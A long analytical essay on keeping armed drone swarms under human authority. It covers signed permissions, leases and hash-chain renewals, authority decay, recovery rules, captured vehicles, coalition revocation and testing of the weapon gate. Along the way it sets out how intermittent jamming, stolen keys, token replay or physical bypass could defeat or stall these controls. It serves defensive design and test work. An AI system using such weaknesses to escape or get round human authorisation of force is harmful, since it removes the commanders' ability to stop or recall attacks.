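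The two-person rule guards against one person acting alone. In a Minuteman launch centre, both crew members compare the order with a code from a sealed envelope, then turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must do the same. Under US Air Force rules, each person must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A second approver for a swarm needs the same competence, because otherwise the second signature shows only that two people were on duty. The brigade's officers also have to judge the attack itself, whereas missile crews check only that an order is genuine.

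The Uptane standard for software updates in cars offers a precedent for the list's row on classifiers and rules. It divides the signing of updates among four roles so that the theft of one key need not compromise the whole system. The Targets role signs the details of each software image, including its digest and size. The Snapshot role signs a record of which images the repository released together, and the Timestamp role signs a statement of whether anything new is available. The Root role distributes and revokes the keys for all four roles.

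Visalom, Antoci and colleagues describe how a car using Uptane communicates with a time server and two repositories. The Image repository lists the software the maker has released, and the Director repository lists which of those releases a particular car should install. A car that performs the full check installs an image only if the two repositories' records of it match.

An engineering authority could sign that it has tested a classifier, and an operational headquarters could sign that vehicle 12 should run it today. Neither signature should let the vehicle use the new classifier to engage. Someone with engagement authority must approve that separately, because the new classifier changes which objects count as a "missile launcher" under an existing permission.

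### Choosing what happens without approval

Sometimes no answer comes, and the vehicle has to do something anyway. A US Air Force test shows how much depends on what people have chosen for that case. The test was part of Golden Horde, a programme to make bombs cooperate in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes how an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs on 15 December 2020. The bombs established radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded, they determined that the jammer was not the most important target and identified two others.

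Somebody had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance commands directing the bombs to those two targets never reached the navigation system. With the jammer ruled out and no other target to follow, the bombs landed by default at what Air & Space Forces Magazine called a fail-safe location, which planners had chosen in advance for a bomb without instructions.

The message missing in this test should have come from the weapons' own software, not from a human approver, but the vehicle is in the same position either way. A falling bomb can't wait, so doing nothing was not an option. If the default had been to continue to the last target considered, the bombs might have attacked the jammer that their rules had just excluded. The test also supports putting software digests in the permission, since a check before take-off could have caught the wrong load if the permission listed the digest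 of the right one.

In Golden Horde's last test, in May 2021, F-16s released six bombs, which accepted the programme's first in-flight target update, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*. Inside Defense's *Golden Horde's third demo showcases expanded radio network to improve weapon connectivity* adds that the update came from the ground and directed the weapons to a new priority target. Such a message changes the target of a live attack, so it needs the whole exchange of request, approval and check. If a weapon accepts the update from anyone on the network, anyone on the network can redirect its attack.

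The default is simple for vehicle 12, because it can continue searching under 0417. A one-way attack drone with ten minutes of battery left needs a preset place to come down with its fuze safe, and someone has to confirm that the place is empty. The commander should sign the default as part of the original permission, so that programmers don't have to invent one.

A swarm should never treat silence as approval to use force. Some designs let a machine proceed unless a person objects within, say, 30 seconds, but an enemy can jam the link and block the objection. Where nobody could answer in time, a narrow permission signed in advance is safer.

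### Approval without judgement

The most serious objection to external authorisation is that approvers may only confirm what the machine proposes. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised it before a congressional commission in September 2026, saying "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes.

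According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras, and people are supposed to validate the targets. Ukrainian officials say that by the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed. Spread evenly over a week, 12,000 detections come to one about every 50 seconds. A hypothetical team with ten analysts on duty at all times would have a little over eight minutes for each detection, and a team with three would have two and a half. Many detections never lead to a strike, so approvers have fewer to review, but the work comes in bursts.

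This evidence shows that the conditions for careless approval exist, but neither the testimony nor the article measures how often approvers accept a wrong proposal, which a buyer would need to know. The trust that Patriot crews placed in the system's labels in 2003 is still a better-documented warning.

Adding approvers helps less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer independently catches 80 per cent of bad requests. If two officers must both agree, 4 per cent of bad requests get through. If any two of three can approve, it is easier to reach enough approvers, but 10.4 per cent get through. A better rule is that one refusal ends the request, whoever else has signed. If all three officers answer, only 0.8 per cent of bad requests then get through, because all three must miss the problem. The gate can't enforce this rule by itself, because two signatures look the same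 whether or not the third officer refused, so the brigade's staff must enforce it.

All of these figures fall towards 20 per cent if the officers copy one another or make the same mistake as the machine. To prevent that, each officer should decide before seeing the others' answers. The device can also show the pictures before the label, and ask the officer what the object is and what stands near it. If the officer types "crane", that answer is far more useful than a reply to a request to confirm a launcher.

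The system should also limit how many requests an officer receives. If she needs three minutes to examine each one properly, she can handle 20 an hour, and the system should refuse the twenty-first or pass it to someone else rather than give her less time for each. Staff can test how many errors she catches by including requests with known ones, such as an address for a vehicle that doesn't exist. If she approves most of these requests, the brigade has no basis for counting her signature as a safeguard.

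The Cipher Brief proposes deciding, for each type of mission, where people should be involved and how that choice affects speed, survivability and the risk of escalation. It would keep individual approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and leave defence against mass drone attacks to supervised machines such as Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one. This division is sensible as long as few types of mission are left to machines and the commander's advance permission limits them to uncrewed targets in a fixed area. It also gives officers more time for high-stakes decisions, such as the one about the launcher, because they don't have to approve every interception.

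The remedy most often missing is enough time for the officer to review the request, but the evidence gets older during the review, as the simulated approval that arrived after 20 seconds showed. An officer can take several minutes if the target is a parked launcher. If it is a truck moving in traffic, the evidence may expire before a careful officer finishes reviewing it, and the request should then fail.

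## Lost contact, captured vehicles and the return of permissions

Commanders sometimes need to withdraw a permission, but the withdrawal works only if the vehicle receives it. Suppose that at noon the brigade gives vehicle 12 a new permission, 0421, to wait over the coast until 13:30 and make one attack on a missile launcher within 50 m of any of three stated points. At 12:40 a patrol reports families sheltering at all three. The brigade signs a revocation, which cancels the permission early, but vehicle 12 is behind the headland and doesn't receive it. The token is genuine and still passes every check in the gate, so the aircraft can make its attack at any time in the next 50 minutes.

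Resending an order to revoke a permission helps if the aircraft comes back into range, but a captor can keep the permission in force by blocking the radio. Gaps in contact are also common. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) points out that reconnaissance vehicles spread out to cover the ground, so designers should expect broken links from the start.

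A vehicle that has lost contact can't determine whether its commander has revoked its permission to engage or has sent nothing new. If it keeps the permission, a revocation it didn't receive has no effect, but if it gives the permission up, anyone with a jammer can disarm it. No protocol removes that choice, but a designer can decide how long the vehicle waits without contact before giving up the permission.

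### What engineers tried on road vehicles

Cars that warn each other by radio have the same problem, since a faulty or hostile car can send false warnings. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) compares the existing remedies. The American system sends every car a list of revoked credentials, and these lists grow long. Under the European standard, credentials expire and a car that has misbehaved can't get new ones. It can still use the ones it holds, for up to seven days if it loads a week's certificates at a time, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). A car carrying three years' worth wouldn't need to request more until those expired.

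Another approach is to order a protected chip in the offending car to disable its own credentials. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes a signed "kill" command that does this, and falls back on revocation lists if an attacker controls the link to the chip. Later designs added a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence makes the chip delete its credentials. An attacker could defeat the simplest version by passing on the heartbeats and dropping only the revocation orders. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) suggests putting the orders inside the heartbeats, so that an attacker can't block the orders without also blocking the heartbeats. Scopelliti and colleagues developed a complete protocol and used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove an upper limit on revocation time even when an attacker drops or delays messages.

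Much of this applies to a swarm, but the lists don't. A hostile car does harm through messages that other cars believe, so the others can protect themselves by ignoring it. Vehicle 12's missile, however, works whether or not the other aircraft believe its messages. Telling the other eleven aircraft that permission 0421 is void wouldn't stop the attack, so the permission has to end inside vehicle 12's own gate, even if no message reaches it.

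### Leases

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless the issuer renews it. If 0421 runs on ten-minute leases and the last renewal reached vehicle 12 at 12:35, the gate stops allowing engagement at 12:45, even if the 12:40 revocation never arrives. An unreachable or captured vehicle keeps its permission no longer than the time left on its lease, provided its clock and gate are intact.

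The lease only starts to run down when the renewals stop. If a captor leaves the radio on and nobody at the brigade notices the loss, the vehicle will keep receiving renewals. The brigade should therefore stop renewing as soon as a vehicle's position reports cease or look wrong. It also shouldn't send several leases in advance, because a captured vehicle could keep using them after the renewals stop.

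Short leases cost availability. Ten-minute leases over 90 minutes need nine renewals per vehicle, including one at noon to start the first. If each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the ground station makes three attempts, a renewal fails with probability 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent. The chance that a vehicle misses at least one of nine is

1 − 0.973⁹ ≈ 22 per cent.

In a swarm of twelve armed vehicles, at least one would temporarily lose its authority on about 95 per cent of missions. The table covers other arrangements under the same illustrative assumptions.

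| Lease | Renewed every | Longest time a vehicle stays armed without contact | Vehicles without authority at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | 39% |
| 10 min | 10 min | 10 min | 22% |
| 10 min | 5 min | 10 min | 4% |
| 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 8% |

Renewing a lease halfway through its term is the best trade-off, because a vehicle that already has a lease must then miss two renewals in a row to lose its authority. But the figures assume that attempts fail independently, and a headland blocks all of them at once. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype for military uncrewed vehicles that retries a failed connection up to three times, 20 seconds apart. An aircraft out of sight for two minutes could miss every attempt, so it is better to spread them over several minutes.

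Bandwidth also limits how often renewals can be sent. The tactical radios in that prototype carried only 3.8 to 5.0 kbit/s in tests. A 3,341-byte renewal with a quantum-resistant signature would take 5 to 7 s to send, and renewing twelve vehicles every five minutes would use about a fifth to slightly more than a quarter of the channel's capacity.

A hash chain, like the one behind Galileo's authentication keys, makes renewals much smaller. Silvio Micali proposed the method for certificates in the 1990s. The brigade's device picks a random number, hashes it 18 times and puts the result in the signed permission. It sends the number hashed 17 times to start the first lease, hashed 16 times for the next renewal, and so on. The vehicle hashes each value it receives and checks that the result matches the previous value. Nobody else can work out the next value, because that would mean reversing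 the hash. Each value is 32 bytes, so renewals for twelve vehicles take less than a second on the same radios. A value can extend the permission by one fixed step, up to the end time that people signed, and can't change anything else in it. Each vehicle needs its own chain so that the brigade can stop renewing one vehicle's permission without disarming the rest.

Leases should cover only the permissions a commander may urgently need to revoke. If vehicle 12 loses its engagement lease, it can still search, report and fly home, because its permissions for those tasks last until their normal expiry.

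Revocation remains useful when the link works. Timings from Rebolo and colleagues imply that a revocation closed a control link in about 29 ms over Wi-Fi, and in about 0.6 s when the commander's part of the route used tactical radio. These are means of seven runs in which a tablet stood in for the vehicle. Each node also passes on any newer revocation list it receives, so a revocation can reach a vehicle by any open route. The lists expire, and a node that stops receiving updates refuses new connections once its list has expired, even if the credentials presented to it have not.

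### Authority that decays in steps

A lease ends a permission all at once. Campbell, in the January 2026 preprint, proposes "authority decay", in which a disconnected vehicle loses its permissions in stages. If *t* is the time since the vehicle last verified its authority with the outside, its authority level is a function *A*(*t*) that can only step down:

| Time since last verification | Permitted | Prohibited |
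|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything authorised before the mission | Nothing within those limits |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sensing, classification, reporting | Recommending an engagement |
| 48 to 72 hours | Passive sensing, status reports | Active classification, targeting |
| 72 hours or more | Self-preservation, a locating beacon | All mission actions |

No policy change is authorised at any step while the vehicle is disconnected, which is consistent with the rule that wider authority must come from outside the swarm.

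The steps are in a sensible order, because the vehicle loses its role in engagements before it loses its sensing tasks. But the thresholds are too long for most drones. Campbell's aircraft scenario lasts 8 to 12 hours, so a swarm that lost contact at take-off would land with full authority, about half a day before the first threshold. This is less of a concern because that scenario prohibits autonomous engagement and the design lets planners set other thresholds. For vehicle 12, the first threshold would have to be about ten minutes. The later ones matter much less, since an aircraft limited to force level 0 does little harm by classifying boats until its search window closes.

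The preprint has not been peer reviewed, its figures are estimates, and it doesn't test whether 24, 48 and 72 hours are good choices for any mission.

Campbell rates how far a vehicle's identity can still be trusted during disconnection, and the rating stays at its highest level for 48 hours instead of 24 if neighbouring vehicles vouch for it. That may be reasonable for deciding which vehicles' sensor reports to trust. An armed swarm needs more care, because if a designer also used the rating to slow the loss of engagement authority, vehicles could extend the time their neighbours are allowed to engage.

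### Clocks and counters

Leases and authority decay both remove permissions as time passes, so anyone who controls a vehicle's clock can control its permissions. A simple program might compute *t* by subtracting the time of the last verified contact from the present time. If the clock's battery fails and the clock restarts at 1 January 1970, *t* becomes about minus 56 years. Because that is less than 24 hours, the vehicle gets full authority back.

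Campbell requires software to treat a clock reading earlier than the start of the mission as a sign of tampering and to drop to zero authority. In this safe mode the vehicle stops operating autonomously, returns to manual control if it can, and waits for recovery. This is fine for a ground sensor, but an aircraft that stops flying itself when nobody can reach it will crash, so an aircraft should lose only its authority to engage.

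To guard against someone turning back the clock, Campbell relies on a hardware clock that detects tampering and a monotonic counter, which is a number in a protected chip that can only increase. The gate can use such a counter to store the number of the latest lease it has accepted, and refuse any earlier one. But a counter doesn't measure time, so the gate can't use it to determine how long the vehicle was switched off. After a restart, the gate should end the engagement permission, even if the mission computer reports that the interruption lasted two seconds. To set the clock again, the gate can send the ground station a random number, as it does when it requests an approval, and accept only a signed reply containing that number and the time.

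In Campbell's view, vehicles without this hardware should not use authority decay for critical decisions. They should start with minimal authority and require human approval for anything consequential.

Scopelliti and colleagues avoid needing a trusted clock in each car because, they argue, current protected processors can't provide one against a realistic attacker. Their chip takes the time from signed messages sent by the road network. This alone isn't enough for a weapon gate, because the clock would stop in a vehicle that received no messages. The gate still needs its own free-running timer, as the frozen clocks in the Guarded Swarms simulation showed.

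### Losing permission fast and regaining it slowly

Lost contact usually comes back, and Burak Oktenli argues in a Modern War Institute article that its return is also dangerous. A weapon may correctly lose its permission to engage when its link drops or its position becomes unreliable, then regain it immediately because of one good reading. His rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

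Without such a rule, a vehicle whose readings hover around a threshold will keep losing and regaining its permission, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. A thermostat that switched the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it would have the same problem, so it switches on at 19 and off at 21. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. On a weapon, the gap means that regaining a permission takes stronger evidence than keeping it.

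*Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), Oktenli's report on a small wheeled robot, gives example limits for reducing and restoring autonomy. The robot combines its sensor readings into a trust score between 0 and 1. It drops a level of autonomy when the score falls below 0.6, and moves back up only when the score is above 0.8 and it has spent a minimum time at the lower level. It can change level at most twice in any ten seconds. Taken literally, that cap could block a reduction in autonomy, so on a weapon it should apply only to increases.

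An illustrative rule for vehicle 12 could use the share of expected messages that arrived in the last ten seconds and the distance between the vehicle's satellite position and its camera-based position. The gate suspends permission to engage at once if fewer than 60 per cent of messages arrive or the positions differ by more than 15 m. To regain permission, the vehicle needs more than 80 per cent of messages and a difference under 10 m for 60 continuous seconds, followed by a fresh signed confirmation from the brigade. The table compares this with a simple rule that uses the 60 per cent and 15 m thresholds both to suspend and to restore permission. Each reading holds until the next row.

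| Time | Messages received | Position difference | Simple rule | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:20:00 | 95% | 4 m | May engage | May engage |
| 12:20:10 | 40% | 6 m | Suspended | Suspended |
| 12:20:20 | 70% | 22 m | Suspended | Suspended |
| 12:20:30 | 65% | 12 m | May engage | Suspended |
| 12:20:40 | 50% | 9 m | Suspended | Suspended |
| 12:20:50 | 85% | 8 m | May engage | Suspended; 60 s count starts |
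| 12:21:20 | 90% | 18 m | Suspended | Suspended; count returns to zero |
| 12:21:30 | 88% | 7 m | May engage | Suspended; count starts again |
| 12:22:30 | 92% | 5 m | May engage | Count complete; vehicle asks the brigade |
| 12:22:50 | 93% | 5 m | May engage | Confirmation arrives; may engage |

Under the simple rule, the permission returns three times in 80 seconds, and twice it lasts only until the next bad reading. Separate thresholds alone would still have restored it at 12:20:50 and 12:21:30. The 60-second count prevents the false recovery at 12:20:50. With the count, however, the permission stays suspended for 2 minutes 40 seconds, and a launcher that appeared and left within that time would escape.

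When people sign a recovery rule as part of the permission, they decide in advance what will suspend engagement and what will restore it, so a vehicle that follows the rule isn't granting itself authority. If the lease has expired, no sensor reading can restore it, and the vehicle must receive a renewal from outside as well as complete the waiting time.

The vehicle must also tie the restored permission to the evidence it was based on. Suppose vehicle 12 was tracking a launcher at 12:20:00 and lost the track in smoke. At 12:22:50 it may be looking at a different truck in the same place. Oktenli would cancel the restored permission if the sensor picture, software version, position solution, track or policy changes before the weapon fires. The brigade's confirmation can include digests and stored values for these, as a mid-mission approval does. A restored permission must also keep the old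 count of uses, because otherwise a jammer could reset the weapon's allowance by interrupting contact.

#### The evidence behind the rule

The principle is sound on ordinary engineering grounds, but there is little evidence for this version of it, and its inventor has a commercial interest in the idea. Oktenli's *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract addressed to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, claims four US provisional patents for such systems and gives numbers for two of them. The patent office doesn't examine provisional applications, which lapse after a year unless the inventor files a full application, so these filings don't show whether the method works.

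The same abstract reports unsafe actions in 3.4 per cent of 350 simulated runs, compared with 42.3 per cent for a single threshold. For the physical tests it proposes, an unsafe action means a speed or turn beyond what the robot's current authority level allows, which is very different from a wrongful shot. The abstract calls the rover operational, but the project page for the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* says that assembly and implementation are still under way.

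*Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), his separate recovery program, combines five kinds of evidence, including sensor trust, the time since lockout and an operator's confirmation, into a score that determines how much authority returns. According to its description, the program lacks signatures on its recovery decisions and a proof that nothing can bypass it. A weapon would need both, along with a firm rule that good sensor readings can't make up for a missing operator confirmation.

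### The jammer's safe zone

An enemy who knows these rules could jam continuously to create an area where the swarm can't shoot. Oktenli replies in his Modern War Institute article that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It may still navigate, sense, hold a track, relay data or return, and some target classes can remain permitted if several independent onboard sensors support them. Keeping full authority would not defeat the jamming, because the vehicle would still have a bad position and an unreliable picture of its surroundings, and it could fire based on them.

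This reply is convincing for vehicle 12 and a parked launcher. If the aircraft keeps watching, it or another weapon can attack later, and the delay does little harm compared with a missile aimed at the wrong place. The reply is weaker where only the link has failed. A vehicle with a good position and a clear view may then have sound evidence for an attack, and it stands down only because its commander would be unable to call the attack off.

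Slow recovery also means that less jamming is needed to keep a suspended vehicle out of action. Under the rule in the timeline, a three-second pulse once a minute would cut the messages received to about 70 per cent and reset the count to zero each time, so an enemy could keep the vehicle suspended while transmitting only 5 per cent of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference takes fewer resources than continuous jamming and is harder to locate. He raises it as a way to falsely trigger the return of a weapon's permission, but it works just as well to keep permission from returning.

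The delay could be fatal in a mass attack. As an illustration, if 20 drones arrived evenly over three minutes and a burst of jamming at the start suspended the defenders for 2 minutes 40 seconds, about 18 would get through before the defenders could fire. Oktenli accepts that a defence against saturation attack needs a different recovery rule but doesn't say what it should be.

One answer is to reduce what the permission depends on. The commander's advance permission to engage uncrewed aircraft in a small area can have a lease long enough to cover the expected attack. Launchers at surveyed positions don't need satellite positioning, and radar can supply the track without a link to headquarters. The gate could then suspend firing if the radar fails but allow it to continue if the radio link is lost. The commander gives up the ability to recall the permission during the lease, perhaps an hour.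 He should accept this only where nothing in the permitted class has people aboard, and friendly aircraft must stay out of the area.

### When someone has the vehicle

A lease limits how long a captured vehicle keeps its permission, but the captor may also want its keys. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) treats stolen credentials as a realistic starting point and lists several sources, including downed drones, suppliers and insiders. A thief with the right key can use a laptop to pose as the missing vehicle by radio. If every vehicle has its own keys, someone who captures vehicle 7 can send false reports only as that vehicle.

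The vehicle can also destroy its keys when someone opens it. A protected chip may keep them in memory that needs constant power, and cut the power if it detects an opened case, an odd voltage or extreme cold. Campbell's design for ground sensors erases keys on tampering. It requires detection of more than 99 per cent of attempts, but nobody has measured whether it achieves this. False alarms will happen, for instance in a hard landing, so erasure should remove the keys that authorise engagement and group membership without stopping an aircraft from flying home.

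Erasure doesn't protect the weapon itself. Someone with tools and time can remove the missile and connect a battery to it, bypassing both the gate and the lease. The bound on a captured vehicle's authority therefore holds only while the vehicle remains as built.

The rest of the swarm then has to exclude the missing member. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), the ground station broadcasts a signed revocation under the group's shared key. The captured drone also has the shared key, but it can't forge the revocation because it lacks the station's signing key. When the group key next changes, the station gives the new key to every member except the removed drone. Until then the captor can still read the group's broadcasts, so the station should change the key immediately after a capture instead of waiting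 for the next scheduled refresh.

Removing a vehicle can also burden those that remain. *P3CDA* (2026), a scheme for drones that work across several control domains, represents all valid authorisations by one short value, which each drone uses to prove that its own authorisation is valid. When an authority removes a drone, the value changes and the other drones must update their proofs. A legitimate drone behind a headland could miss the update and be rejected by its neighbours. For a swarm with poor links, it is better to list the removed vehicles, because the others can then keep their credentials. Rebolo and colleagues use two such lists, one for evicting a captured node completely and one for cancelling a single permission.

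The response to a captured vehicle can't start until somebody suspects the capture. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that a compromised vehicle may behave well at first and turn hostile later, so checking its identity only when it joins is not enough. The paper recommends that vehicles keep judging each other's behaviour and combine their observations. A score based on those observations is useful for withholding authority from a suspect vehicle, but a high score shouldn't restore authority, because a patient intruder can earn one by behaving well.

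### Joining and leaving a coalition swarm

Capture is harder to handle when the vehicles belong to several countries. In their 2025 conference paper *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, Lassfolk and Kari want partners to be able to add and remove drones quickly during a battle, when losses are heavy and replacements arrive from different armies. Before deployment, each drone receives a certificate from its own country's issuer and the public keys of the issuers it should trust. It attaches the certificate to every message, along with the time, a sequence number and a signature. A new drone can identify its neighbours by listening, without transmitting and revealing its position. Drawing on earlier work, Lassfolk and Kari expect the added authentication data to make messages with 500 to 1,000 bytes of data 13 to 27 per cent longer.

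A drone that isn't transmitting can't request a lease, but if the ground station broadcasts the hash-chain values, the drone can renew its permission by receiving them. The station won't know whether the renewal arrived.

The certificates Lassfolk and Kari describe have to last a long time because equipment may sit in a depot for years. Long-lived certificates are a risk if a drone is captured, so they suggest either shorter lifetimes or a blacklist. Long lifetimes are less risky if the certificate proves only who built and owns the drone, and any permission to engage comes from a separate lease that lasts a few minutes. A captor with a ten-year certificate can then impersonate a coalition member until someone blacklists the certificate, but any authority to fire expires within minutes.

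Lassfolk and Kari leave open who may blacklist a drone and how to distribute the blacklist securely during a mission. The first question is difficult because no country controls all the equipment, and a partner that could expel any drone could cripple an ally's defence by mistake. One workable division would let each country expel only its own drones, but let any commander bar any drone from the area and permissions he controls. The commander wouldn't need the owner's consent because he would only be reducing authority, and the owner could still use the drone elsewhere.

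A drone that leaves the swarm in an orderly way needs fewer emergency measures than one that is lost or captured. The crew unloads the weapon, reads the log and the count of uses, and erases the mission keys. The ground station gives the remaining members a new group key. If the drone later goes to another country's unit, its new commander has to issue a new permission, because the old one was for a mission that is over.

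## Testing whether the separation holds

An enforcement gate rarely has anything to refuse in ordinary use. When no one sends an unpermitted weapon command, a gate that would block every such command behaves exactly like one that would let them all through, so a year of uneventful flying is almost no evidence that the gate works. Whoever accepts or rejects the swarm needs results from tests in which people deliberately sent the gate commands it should refuse.

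### The property to be shown

No weapon command may leave the gate unless a valid permission covers that vehicle, place, time, target class, force level and count, whatever the mission software does. For a chain of three links, every release must satisfy

act ∈ *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ *L*₃ and *N* ≤ *C*,

where *N* is the number of releases under the grant so far, by all vehicles together and including this one, and *C* is the cap.

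The condition about the mission software is the most demanding because testers have to assume that the mission computer may send any message at any moment, including messages no engineer would write.

The property covers only commands that pass through the gate, so the path table must separately show that no other route reaches the weapon. "Target class" means the classifier's label, so a gate that permits firing on a water tanker labelled "launcher" still satisfies the property. A gate that never permits firing satisfies it too, so the contract must also require that valid commands get through.

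The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable" requirements among the usual difficulties with autonomous systems. The separation requirement is testable, since one wrongful release shows that the system has violated it. The guidebook also recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to its evidence.

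### What the Pentagon requires of testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, which must include unfamiliar examples and account for erroneous inputs. They must measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, and how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also use simulation to explore failures and degraded states, and plan how to detect changes after fielding that may require new tests.

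The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, so it wouldn't apply to a task allocator trained that way. This gap matters less for the gate, which contains no learned software and which testers can examine regardless of how the allocator was trained.

Oktenli notes in his Modern War Institute article that the Pentagon already requires most of the necessary tests, but has not made it standard to observe the permission state over time. The manual mentions cognitive electronic attack only as an example, although he reads it as directing tests under such attacks. A buyer who wants particular jamming tests should therefore write them into the contract.

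### Checking the rules by machine

The easiest faults to fix are those found in the rules before anyone has built a gate. A model checker can find them by exploring every state that a small model of the system can reach, much as Alloy does. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives each aircraft three clock settings (before, inside or after the time window), two positions, two labels, three counts, a valid or expired lease, and power on or off. One aircraft then has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 states, and two have 20,736. Adding six messages, each either in transit or not, brings the total to about 1.3 million, which an ordinary computer can search quickly.

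The search is good at finding unlucky sequences of events that a test team wouldn't think of. Suppose vehicle 12 uses its one attack under token 0418, and its gate deletes the spent token to save memory. The ground station never received an acknowledgement of the first delivery, so it resends the token. The gate has no record of 0418, so it accepts the token as new and sets the count to one. Every message is genuine, but the vehicle can now attack a second time. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a record of used token numbers until the tokens expire.

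Model checking covers only the model, so it won't catch a programmer's mistake in implementing a sound rule, or a fault that needs three vehicles if the model has only two. A proof about the program itself rules out many of the ways the code could depart from the rule. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used such proofs on uncrewed vehicles.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes two of the products that made this practical. One is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what memory and devices other programs may use. Its designers proved that it does exactly what its specification requires, which rules out several common memory errors and protects programs' data from unauthorised reading or change. The other is CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into provably equivalent assembly language.

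In the HACMS design, seL4 kept the camera software in one partition and the code that communicated with the flight controls and the ground station in another. A flight of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter tested this design in Arizona in February 2017. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the helicopter flew its course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

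A gate that shares a processor with the mission software needs the same isolation. The HACMS proofs also covered protection against malformed and unauthenticated messages. A weapon gate needs a further proof that it refuses an authenticated order from someone without the authority to give it.

Fisher and colleagues attribute success partly to developing code and proofs together instead of verifying existing software. A buyer should therefore require the proof in the original contract, but only for the gate. A few thousand lines is a realistic size, since seL4 has roughly 10,000.

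Engineers who prove a program correct assume that the processor works as its makers describe and that the specification expresses what the commander wants. If the specification requires the vehicle to be inside the permitted area but doesn't restrict the point of impact, they can prove a program correct even though it lets the vehicle fire at something outside that area.

### Making one field wrong, then two

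Next, testers test the built gate with an electrical recorder connected in place of the weapon, because a faulty gate might log "refused" and still send a pulse. They first send a valid fire command under token 0418, which the gate should allow. Then they resend the command with one field wrong at a time and the rest correct.

| Check | Small error | Large error | Missing or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
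| Signature | One bit changed | Signed by someone outside the chain | No signature |
| Chain | Link 2 comes from another grant | Link 2 allows only searching | Link 2 absent |
| Holder | Vehicle 11's key | A key from another brigade | No key |
| Time | Strike one second after 11:00:00 | Strike the next day | Clock unavailable |
| Place | Impact 1 m outside the permitted circle | Impact 3 km away | Position sources disagree |
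| Target class | Right label, older classifier | Label "truck" | No label |
| Force level | One step above the limit | A level that isn't on the scale | Blank |
| Remaining count | Second shot on a count of one | Stored count of −1 | Memory unreadable |

Token 0418 already allows the highest force level, so testers need another token, limited to level 3, to try one step above the limit.

The table contains 24 tests, and trying every pair of wrong fields takes C(8, 2) × 3 × 3 = 252 more. Testing pairs can expose faults that tests with one wrong field miss. For example, if the gate's code records each error by flipping a flag that starts at 0, a second error flips the flag back to 0, so the gate refuses a command with one wrong field but allows a command with two.

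The manual describes combinatorial testing as a systematic way to test how inputs interact. As an illustration, an automated bench that takes five seconds per command would finish these 276 tests in 23 minutes. It could also try all 65,535 wrong combinations of the values in under four days, which is a short time for testing a weapon.

A refusal counts as a pass only if the log shows that the gate refused the command for the reason being tested. If testers change the time in a token without re-signing it, the signature check fails and the time check never runs. They need test signing keys so that each wrong token is valid in every other respect. They should repeat the valid command after each batch, because a broken gate that refuses everything would pass every refusal test. Before delivery, they must confirm that the gate refuses tokens signed with the test keys.

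Other methods in the manual can find errors that nobody put in a table. In fuzz testing, a program sends the gate random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, a second team could write its own gate program from the same specification, and testers would feed both programs a million tokens. If one program treats an empty list of target classes as "none" and the other treats it as "all", their outputs will differ and testers can find the mistake.

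### Safety guidance on unintended firing

Refusal also matters for weapon safety, even without an attacker. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) updated a 2007 guide, and its precepts are recommendations. A programme should document the engineering reasons for any departure from them, and the official who accepts the risk should approve the departure. The guide predates the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and cites paragraphs of the 2012 version.

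The guide recommends that a vehicle recognise an invalid command as invalid, not perform it, report it and revert to a predefined action. Testers should check the report and the predefined action as well as the refusal. But the guide's definition of a valid command is too broad for a swarm, because it covers any command the system is "allowed or capable to perform in the current mode". The Patriot batteries in 2003, for example, were in a mode that allowed them to fire. A buyer should keep the four responses but judge validity by the token.

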